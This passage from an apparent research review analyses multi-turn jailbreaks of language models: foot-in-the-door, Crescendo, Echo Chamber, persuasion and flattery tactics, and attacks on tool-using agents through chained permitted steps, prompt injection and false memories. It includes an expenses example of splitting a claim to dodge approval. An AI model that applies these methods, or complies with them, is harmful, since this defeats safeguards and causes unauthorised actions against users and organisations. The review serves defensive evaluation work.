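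One defence was unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The testers still recovered sensitive biological knowledge, which suggests the training had made the knowledge harder to reach without erasing it.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the attackers were skilled people and had several turns. They might also have beaten the defences with one well-written message. They used different tactics, so their earlier messages did not all prepare the last one in the same way.

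Ha and colleagues condensed 537 conversations from this study's public dataset into lists and code. The testers sent 2,912 messages across these conversations, or about five in each. The dataset includes only successful attacks, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it alone.

### A foot in the door

Psychologists have found that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect they call "foot in the door". In the version for language models, the attacker first asks harmless questions about a subject and, after the model has answered them, makes the harmful request as the next step. This request can state the subject openly, whereas the last message of a Crescendo attack may be meaningless without the earlier messages.

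This makes it possible to send the same final message with and without the earlier ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did so with 1,500 scripted conversations of five messages each, which they had GPT-5 write. Of these, 1,000 were about illegal activities:

| Model | Final message alone | With the earlier messages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | +32.0 |
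| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | +32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | −1.1 |

The earlier messages made a large difference to four of the seven models. The final message contains the same excuse for asking in both columns, so the difference between the columns comes from the earlier messages. Because of that excuse, the left-hand column is not a true baseline.

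The judge model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed with human labels 98% of the time. But about one in nine of the answers it marked as harmful were not harmful according to the human labels, so the small changes at the bottom of the table are uncertain.

The earlier messages mattered much less in the other 500 conversations, which asked the models to set out offensive views. When sent only the final message, the five GPT models complied between 71% and 88% of the time. Adding the earlier messages raised the rate for three of them and lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, by 8 and 11 points respectively. Some models may have treated the final messages as legitimate requests for an explanation, in which case they would rarely have refused them even without the earlier messages.

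Single-message tests can mislead. When the GPT models were given only the final messages about illegal activities, GPT-4o mini looked by far the safest of the five. With the history included, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano both did better. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) likewise found that closed frontier models ranked differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

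Li and colleagues ran a similar attack with a plain harmful request as the baseline. Its success rate was far above the baseline on all four of their models:

| Model | Plain request | Foot in the door |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 44% |

These gains combine the effect of the conversation with that of having more messages, which only controlled comparisons can separate.

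### Echo Chamber

*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, developed by the security company NeuralTrust, that depends even more on the model's own words. The attacker starts with innocent-looking fragments that hint at a subject and lets the model fill in the rest. The attacker then picks the most useful part of the answer, asks the model to expand on it, and repeats this until the text contains what the attacker wanted.

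A contestant could treat the quiz host this way by asking for a few sentences about places in Australia that tourists overlook, and then for more about the second one. The contestant never names Canberra. The last question refers to text the host wrote, so the host would have to contradict itself to refuse. Alobaid and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this tendency to stay consistent, but they did not test that explanation separately.

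One test compared Echo Chamber with Crescendo and with DAN, an old single-message attack that tells the model to play a character without rules. It used 12 harmful tasks and seven models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven refused every task when asked directly. Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, Crescendo 28.6% and DAN 9.5%.

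The samples are small. Twelve tasks on seven models make 84 runs, and Crescendo's 28.6% fits 24 successes in 84. Echo Chamber's published percentages fit 36 successes in 80 runs, so four runs seem to be missing. If all four failed, its rate would be 42.9%, which is still higher than Crescendo's but not by enough to settle which method is stronger. Crescendo did better on fraud and manipulation, at 66.7% against 50.0%. NeuralTrust invented one of the attacks it was comparing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets.

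In a separate manual test, Alobaid and colleagues tried three tasks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. They succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model, and moderation stopped the other. They allowed themselves up to four attempts at each task, and usually edited and resent any message that the model refused. This shows that a determined person could get past these systems in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often a first attempt would work.

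The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are a reason not to call any model immune. It resisted almost all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's foot-in-the-door scripts, and they describe it as nearly immune to them. Echo Chamber succeeded against the same model on 72.7% of tasks, apparently 8 out of 11. The two tests used different requests and judges, which may explain part of the gap. But Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts were fixed in advance, while Echo Chamber's attacker could react to each answer, and a model that resists fixed scripts may still comply with an attacker who adapts.

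### Measuring persuasion

The foot-in-the-door technique is one of many that psychologists have studied in people. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether other such techniques also work on language models, using seven principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless request, asking GPT-4o mini to insult the user. It called them a jerk 19% of the time when asked outright, but every time when they first got it to call them a bozo. Across 28,000 conversations, which covered seven persuasion principles and also included requests about restricted drugs, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

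The follow-up is the paper behind Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, a July 2026 article from the university. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The request was always for help making a regulated substance. They used six substances, and for each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt without the persuasion. With 500 conversations for every combination, this came to:

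3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already answered | 47% | 83% |
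| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A lack of time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect and, judging by the published examples, is the only one of the seven that used an earlier exchange. Without it, the average rise is about 12 points instead of 16. The researchers say the control prompts were similar to the persuasive ones in length and context, but in the published example for commitment, the control is just the final question. The gain could therefore come from the model's earlier agreement or from any related chemistry in the conversation. Starting the control with an equally long but unrelated question would help separate the two explanations.

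The control column covers the same models and substances throughout, but compliance ranges from 19% to 57% depending on how the researchers worded a supposedly neutral request. Those differences are larger than the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording.

The 16-point rise applies to borderline requests, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. That was a sensible way to detect an effect, but it leaves open whether persuasion would work on requests that models refuse almost every time, such as those about nerve agents. When Lennart Meincke told Penn Today that people can "bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques", he was describing a result for borderline requests.

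Meincke and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models resist persuasion better than older models, because the rise was about 40 points in the first study and 16 in the second. But the studies used different models and different mixes of requests, and the second did not test its models with reasoning switched off, so the smaller rise could have other causes. The reasoning did sometimes mention the tactic, in one case describing the user as trying to "butter me up".

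The researchers suggest that models pick up these patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers. They call this behaviour "parahuman" and stress that it requires no feelings or understanding. They consider this the most plausible explanation but have not tested it.

### Flattery and false doubt

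A more extreme example comes from Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI. *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* (2026) describes one conversation of about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026. The tester repeatedly praised the model, let it choose what to do next and falsely claimed that parts of its answers were not appearing on the screen. The model began to express doubt about its abilities and proposed further tests of its limits. Its answers progressed from swear words to malicious code and finally to instructions for making an explosive.

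Mindgard's claim that the tester never asked for any of this directly is only partly true. At one point the model offered a list of things to explore, and the tester chose an option that mentioned malicious code and weapons, though the model had written that option itself. A filter that checked only the user's messages would have found compliments, complaints about missing text and a number from a list.

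Mindgard argues that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and says that the model deserves respectful treatment, makes it susceptible to flattery. Mindgard does not report comparing flattery with a neutral tone, and it had previously got Grok, a model from another company, to offer dangerous material without flattery. In the Wharton study, praise was among the weakest of the seven principles. The length of the conversation, the tester's skill or the false claims about missing text may have mattered more than flattery.

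This is a vendor's report of a single case. Mindgard does not say how many conversations failed, whether the method worked again or whether anyone independent checked the instructions. It also has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that businesses need continuous testing. The company says it e-mailed Anthropic on 17 April 2026 and received a reply about a banned account. It wrote back the same day to correct the misunderstanding, wrote again on 22 April and published on 5 May.

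Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as having a "substantially improved safety profile" compared with earlier Claude models, and lists multi-turn testing among its evaluations. One successful attack doesn't contradict that, because a safer model can still fail. To find out how often this approach works, researchers would have to repeat it many times and test the flattery and the false claims separately.

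## Order, length or repeated tries: what makes multi-turn attacks succeed

A multi-turn attack might succeed because its messages become harmful gradually, because the conversation is long, or because the attacker gets several tries. Tests, mostly on models from 2023 to 2025, suggest that gradual escalation helps attackers against many models and that length alone adds little. Extra tries also raise the published success rates, but it is still unclear how much they explain the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single prompts.

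As a defence, limiting retries would weaken an attack that depends on luck but do less against one that usually works the first time.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is then

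1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that they all fail. If p is 1%, the probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who asks 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of at least one answer from a model that refuses 99% of the time.

Extra tries can make a multi-turn attack look more powerful than it is. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time over five turns. It attributes the gain to gradual steering and suggests that long conversations weaken a model's defences. But if each try had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 88% of the time. Extra tries alone could therefore account for the whole gain, although the figures don't prove this because real tries are rarely independent.

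### Why real tries are not independent

One reason is that a model is much more likely to answer some requests than others. Suppose it answers 1% of a set of harmful requests on the first try. If every request has a 1% chance of being answered, trying each one 100 times will get answers to about 63% of them. But if the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest, 100 tries will still get answers to only 1%. The formula therefore gives an upper limit when requests differ in difficulty, provided the tries don't influence each other.

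Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model repeatedly at different temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two settings with the same average single-try success rate can therefore give very different results after many tries.

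Repeating an attack can add much less than it would if each try were independent. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, ran sets of scripted multi-turn attacks up to ten times each. On GPT-4.1 mini, the CoSafe set succeeded 1.9% of the time in one try and 4.4% within ten, measured with the filter Llama Guard. Ten independent tries, each with a 1.9% chance, would have reached 17.5%.

Tries in the same conversation can also affect each other, because the model's earlier refusals and answers are part of its input. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on 159 harmful requests. An attack that hadn't succeeded after five turns could continue in the same conversation for up to five more. The table gives their results for four models released in 2026. The "if independent" columns apply the formula to two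 tries, counting each block of five turns as one try.

| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | 10 turns | If independent | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | 10 turns | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 13.2% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.1% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
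| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 71.4% | 26.4% | 46.5% | 45.8% |

X-Teaming did worse than the formula predicted on all four models. The first five turns had probably already succeeded on the easier requests, and the failed messages left in the conversation may have made the model more likely to refuse. ActorBreaker came within a point of the prediction on three of the four. Five more turns of that attack helped about as much as a second, independent attack would have, as we would expect if most of the benefit came from trying again.

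### Asking again or building up to it

In the foot-in-the-door test described earlier, Li and colleagues also tried a persistent version, in which the attacker responded to each refusal by slightly rewording the same request and asking again, up to a fixed number of times. In the last column, we calculate how many independent plain requests it would take to match the foot-in-the-door result.

| Model | Plain request | Persistence | Foot in the door | Independent requests needed |
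|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | About 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | About 3 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | About 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | About 11 |

Persistence added only two to six points. Li and colleagues describe the persistent and gradual conversations as comparable in length, so this is good evidence that more turns alone are not enough. The lengths may not match exactly, because refusals are usually shorter than helpful answers.

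The test is weaker evidence about repeated tries, because the persistent attacker never started a new conversation. Two independent requests, each with a 12% chance of success, would succeed at least once 23% of the time, which is more than persistence achieved on GPT-4o. Earlier refusals in the conversation may have made the next one more likely. An attacker who opens a new chat for each try avoids this, and automated Crescendo attacks remove refused messages from the conversation for a similar benefit.

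The last column shows that three to eleven new chats could match the gradual attack's success rate if the tries were independent. Since some requests are harder than others, the true number is probably higher, and for some models plain requests may never be enough. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripted conversations are better evidence that earlier messages can help an attack succeed. The scripts allowed no retries, but the earlier messages made a large difference for four of the seven models.

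### Changing the order

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues placed a series of preparatory questions before the harmful one. They compared questions that became steadily more harmful, questions that were all mild, and questions of mixed severity in random order. All three versions had the same number of turns.

| Model | Rising order | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
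| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The Llama 3 results give the clearest support for a gradual rise. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of two, which suggests 50 requests per test. With samples of that size, chance is unlikely to explain why 82% is so far above 46% and 48%.

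Results on the other models were more mixed. Order made little difference on Mistral and Qwen2, where almost everything worked. On the two Vicuna models, random order did very badly, but mild questions worked as well as a gradual rise, so escalation was unnecessary. Li and colleagues say that rising order had the largest advantage on well-protected models such as ChatGLM and Llama 3. On ChatGLM, however, the advantage was only 8 and 14 points, which could be due to chance with 50 requests.

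The experiment also can't show whether the whole sequence matters or only its end. In the rising version, the most harmful preparatory question always comes just before the final request, so the last increase in harmfulness is small. Keeping that question in place and shuffling the others would distinguish between the two explanations.

The pace at which the questions became more harmful also mattered, at least on some models. Li and colleagues tried seven paces, all ending at the same level of harm. The final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3, but only from 86% to 100% on Vicuna-7B. No single pace was best on every model. Raising the harm at every step succeeded 68% of the time on Llama 3 in this test, compared with 82% in the previous one, so some of the variation may come from chance or small differences in the set-up.

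All seven models date from 2023 or 2024. A further test, which included the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash, compared three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. The simplest followed a fixed plan, and the most elaborate used several cooperating models to revise the plan during the conversation. Between these two versions, the success rate rose from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o. Better planning therefore seems to help even when the attacker gets no more tries, although the most elaborate version also had more computing resources for planning.

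### How much of the conversation does an attack need?

Length alone doesn't seem to explain why these attacks work, because a successful conversation often still succeeds when shortened. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting one earlier message and its reply, keeping the attacker's last message, and generating a new final answer. Successful attacks still succeeded after 52.9% of these deletions and failed after 47.1%.

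Both figures are hard to interpret. The new final answer is also a new try, so some attacks would have failed on the second run even with nothing deleted. He and colleagues do not report a control test for this, so 47.1% may overstate how many turns were essential. On the other hand, two earlier turns might serve the same purpose, in which case deleting either one alone would make no difference, even though the attack needs one of them.

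Wei and colleagues removed more of the conversation. They took the attacker's last message, then the last two, and so on, and sent each selection unchanged in a new chat. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that gets about as harmful an answer as the original attack:

effective horizon = smallest k for which replay score ≥ original score − ε

Here ε is a small allowed drop in the judge's score. Dividing the horizon by the original number of messages gives the share of the conversation that the attack still needs.

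Successful attacks of three to five turns needed, on average, between 50% and 60% of their messages to work. In the largest sample, 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages out of five. Two-turn attacks averaged 73% with X-Teaming and 68% with another attack, TROJail. Since a two-turn attack needs either one message (50%) or both (100%), these averages imply that 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks worked with the last message alone.

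These results are further evidence against length being the main reason multi-turn attacks succeed. However, they may underestimate how much of the conversation an attack needs. A five-turn attack is replayed up to five times at different lengths, and one chance success on a short replay is enough to lower its horizon. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating each replay would give more reliable estimates.

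They also warn that reproducing an attack is easier than discovering it. The attacker may have needed the earlier turns to find out which later messages would work, even if those messages would also work without them.

An attack may not need separate turns. When Ha and colleagues turned successful conversations into single messages, the messages often worked about as well as the originals. However, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on how the attacker structures the input.

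### Turn limits, retries and judges

Published attacks differ so much in their budgets and judges that their success rates are weak evidence of which method is best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

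They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three different judges all had to count the answer as a success. The results on GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Small budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot in the door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
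| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column, while foot in the door falls from second place to last. With the smaller budget, Chain of Attack lost 35 points but foot in the door lost only 6. Nearly all of foot in the door's lead came from its lenient judge. Requiring three judges to agree probably misses some real successes, so the last column is better for comparing attacks than for estimating the true risk.

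This also affects how much weight to give Li and colleagues' 71% success rate for the foot-in-the-door attack on GPT-4o. On the same model, Zhang and colleagues measured 86.8% with the attack's own judge and 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. A lenient judge could make a gradual approach look more effective than it is, because a friendly conversation may be more likely to end in a partly helpful answer that such a judge counts as a success.

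Another of their tests supports the case for repeated tries. X-Teaming starts each run with a different plan, while Crescendo uses the same general plan every time and relies on randomness for variety. With the same rules for retries, the two methods reached similar success rates after enough runs. Trying again may therefore matter more than changing the plan. But each run was a full conversation, so this doesn't show that repeated single messages would do as well.

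Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing messages made the largest difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, both write each message after seeing the model's last reply. This suggests that adapting to the model's replies helps, although the two attacks also differ from the rest in other ways.

MultiBreak shows similar problems with scripted attacks. It contains 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 harmful goals, and Song and colleagues compared it with four older collections. These are their results on GPT-4.1 mini:

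| Collection | Llama Guard, 1 try | Llama Guard, 10 tries | GPT-4o mini, 1 try | GPT-4o mini, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 74.8% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| MHJ (human testers) | 40.2% | 55.7% | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 7.8% | 18.0% | 63.9% | 83.6% |
| RedQueen | 6.2% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 93.0% |
| CoSafe | 1.9% | 4.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% |

The measured success rate depends on whether Llama Guard or GPT-4o mini is the judge. For a single try with CoSafe, the rate is 2% with one judge and 55% with the other. It also depends on the number of tries. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RedQueen's success rate is well below that of the human testers' conversations after one try but above it after ten, when it almost matches MultiBreak's.

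Which judge is more accurate depends on the model under test, so choosing one judge doesn't solve the problem. In a sample labelled by people, the GPT judge matched the human labels on 91% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and Llama Guard on 79%. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the GPT judge matched on 13% and Llama Guard on 77%.

MultiBreak's lead comes partly from how Song and colleagues built it. They kept conversations that had succeeded against a group of models, and used the same two judges to select them and score the results. This selection also weakens their claim that conversations expose more vulnerabilities than single messages, because the single messages came from a different method.

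Other evidence suggests that neither single-message nor multi-turn attacks are always stronger. He et al. tested both on HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, which looks for one effective message, succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 47% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 64% and 23% for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 11% for Crescendo and 41% for ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack.

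### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Their example of a flawed comparison is a medical trial that measures survival after three years on one treatment and after two years on another. Comparing a single message with a five-turn conversation is similarly flawed if the first attacker gets one chance to succeed and the second gets five.

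A fair comparison of success rates would use the same model, safeguards, requests, judge and threshold for success. For multi-turn attacks, it would also have to hold constant the total number of messages to the model, including retries and restarts, and any feedback the attacker gets from a judge.

The evidence so far shows that neither order, length nor repeated tries explains every result on its own. Gradual conversation beat persistence on all four models Li and colleagues tested, which length alone can't explain. Extra tries can't explain the gain from earlier messages in Kumarappan and Mujoo's fixed scripts. Careful ordering isn't always necessary, since mild questions worked as well as escalating ones on two models, and many attacks still worked with half their messages removed.

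Two further conditions would help measure how much each explanation contributes. In one, the attacker would make the same request in a series of new chats, using as many messages as the gradual attack. In the other, the request would follow a long, harmless conversation about an unrelated subject. Researchers could run both on current models, because even GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the more resistant models in Wei and colleagues' test, gave harmful answers in 14% of the five-turn X-Teaming attacks.

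## From unsafe answers to unsafe actions: attacks on agents with tools

An attack on an agent can do harm through several permitted steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. In one test on models from 2024 and 2025, attacks of this kind succeeded about 91% of the time. In a larger test, mostly on models from 2026, people who tried to make an agent pay the wrong recipient almost always failed. The two tests counted different things as harm, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

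No one seems to have published a test of poem-form prompts on agents with tools. These prompts often get harmful answers from chatbots, but the idea that they would also get harmful actions from agents is an inference.

### Four permitted steps

Suppose a company has an agent that handles expenses. It can split claims, edit their descriptions, file them, and pay any claim under £100. Larger claims need a manager's approval. An employee who has bought a £360 chair makes four requests over an afternoon:

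1. Split the claim into four parts of £90, to keep the records tidy.
2. Give each part its own description.
3. File the four parts as separate claims.
4. Pay everything that is waiting and under the limit.

The company's rules allow each step, but together the steps pay out £360 that no manager approved. If a₁ to a₄ are the four actions and s₄ is the state of the accounts after the last one, then

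permitted(a₁), permitted(a₂), permitted(a₃), permitted(a₄) ⇏ acceptable(s₄)

The sign ⇏ means "does not imply". A check on each action separately would pass all four. To catch the problem, a check would have to detect that the four claims came from one receipt.

The agent's work also outlasts the conversation. The split claims stay in the company's system, so the last request doesn't need to mention the chair and could come a week later in a new session.

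The attacker need not be the employee. A stranger could influence the same steps through a prompt injection in a receipt or invoice.

Actions can be easier to score than answers, because a test can check whether an agent transferred money, for example. Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, helped establish this kind of testing. AgentHarm gives agents openly harmful tasks. But an agent that lacks the skill to finish a harmful task will look safe on such a test.

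### Refusing in words, then acting

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message to a model with tools that added pressure or a jailbreak-style framing. Twenty fixed rules flagged forbidden tool calls, such as a transfer without an approval number. The main measure is

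conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

The results for five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 were:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools | Of those, unsafe with tools and jailbreak-style framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
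| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The jailbreak-style framing had a clear effect only on Qwen3-14B. The changes for Mistral and Gemma could be due to chance, because the margins of error are up to nine points either way.

Command R's low rate reflects how rarely it used tools, not good judgement. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

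The chat and tool versions did not match exactly, because the tool versions named the tools the model should use. Some of the gap between their results could also be chance, and sending each chat message twice would show how much. Still, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same kind of gap in every model tested, with simulated tools and seven known families of jailbreak.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the pattern of activity associated with refusal inside the models. In four of the five, it was weaker when tools were available. In all five, unsafe calls were more common when the pattern was weaker. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of those calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends on the form of a request as well as on how harmful it is, though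 the pattern explains only part of the gap.

### Chains of innocent-looking calls

*STAC*, short for "sequential tool attack chaining" (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known test of how a series of permitted steps can cause harm. Researchers at Amazon and the University of California, Berkeley first posted it in September 2025. In one example, an agent compresses a document to save space, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy.

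Each STAC case is a chain of two to six tool calls, of which only the last does harm. A language model planned the chains, and the researchers' software ran every call in a simulated bank, office or other setting to confirm that it worked. The agent under test then received a conversation in which it had already made every call but the last. An attacker model had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call.

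The researchers produced 483 cases and tested eight agents:

| Model behind the agent | Success on the first try | Success within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |
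| Average | 80.0% | 91.2% |

The agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases. Magistral Small had the lowest attack success rate partly because it sometimes lacked the skill to complete the task.

The earlier steps explain less of this success than the name suggests. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also sent a single message with the same final goal but no earlier conversation. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Part of this 22-point difference comes from extra tries, because the full attack had up to three and the single message had one. Across the eight agents, the second and third tries added 11 points.

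Many of the final requests probably look like ordinary work, such as clearing out an old archive, and an agent that always refused them would be of little use. A careful agent would warn the user that the archive holds the only copy. STAC's success rates therefore reflect how often agents overlook the consequences of their actions more than how often they knowingly break a rule.

The set-up also favoured the attacker. The agents had no chance to refuse the earlier steps, because the researchers had written that part of the conversation. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for instance with a stolen account. That is possible, but forging a history is a different attack from talking an agent through the whole chain. The attacker model also knew what tools and data the agent had. GPT-4.1 planned the chains, judged the results and was one of the targets.

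The researchers removed one of these advantages in a smaller test with real file and browser software, where the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools. The attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time with prepared chains and 12.5% without. Because there were only 32 matched tasks, the true rates could be anywhere from about 21% to 53% with chains and 5% to 28% without (Wilson intervals). Preparation seems to help, but 91% is not a good estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

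### Planted memories and longer attacks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Stony Brook University, compares five routes to a harmful action. In two, the attacker is the user, who either persuades the agent over several messages or leads it through a chain of harmless-looking tool calls. In the other three, which use prompt injection, the planted text gradually changes the agent's goal (for example, from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand), adds a task to the one the user set, or leaves something false in the agent's memory.

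In the expenses example, an invoice might contain a line saying that the user likes to pay this supplier without checks. If the agent saves that as a user preference, the attack can take effect later, when the supplier sends another invoice.

Jiang and colleagues ran 644 test cases, with these success rates:

| Model behind the agent | Persuasion | Tool chain | Changed goal | Added task | False memory |
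|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 90% | 67% | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 96% | 16% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 39% |

Tool chains were the most successful attack against all six agents. Jiang and colleagues adapted their method from STAC, so this result partly repeats the earlier one and doesn't independently confirm it. The study does add a useful comparison, because the researchers chose harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused to carry out. Chains of smaller requests still got an agent running on GPT-5.1 to complete 95% of them.

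A model's resistance to one attack route was also a poor predictor of its resistance to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out an added task, but it acted on false memories in 39% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash mostly kept to its original goal but did worst of the six models on false memories.

The study also compares adding a task gradually with adding it in one planted message. The gradual version raised the success rate from 51% to 87% on Llama 3.1 and from 2% to 22% on GPT-5.1. It made almost no difference on Gemini 3 Flash, and both versions failed every time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the single message was a stock text from AgentDojo, while an attacker model tailored the gradual version to each case. The gains therefore reflect both the gradual steps and the better-written attacks.

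The paper wrongly gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9% and bases a general conclusion on that figure, but the five rates in its table average 60.2%.

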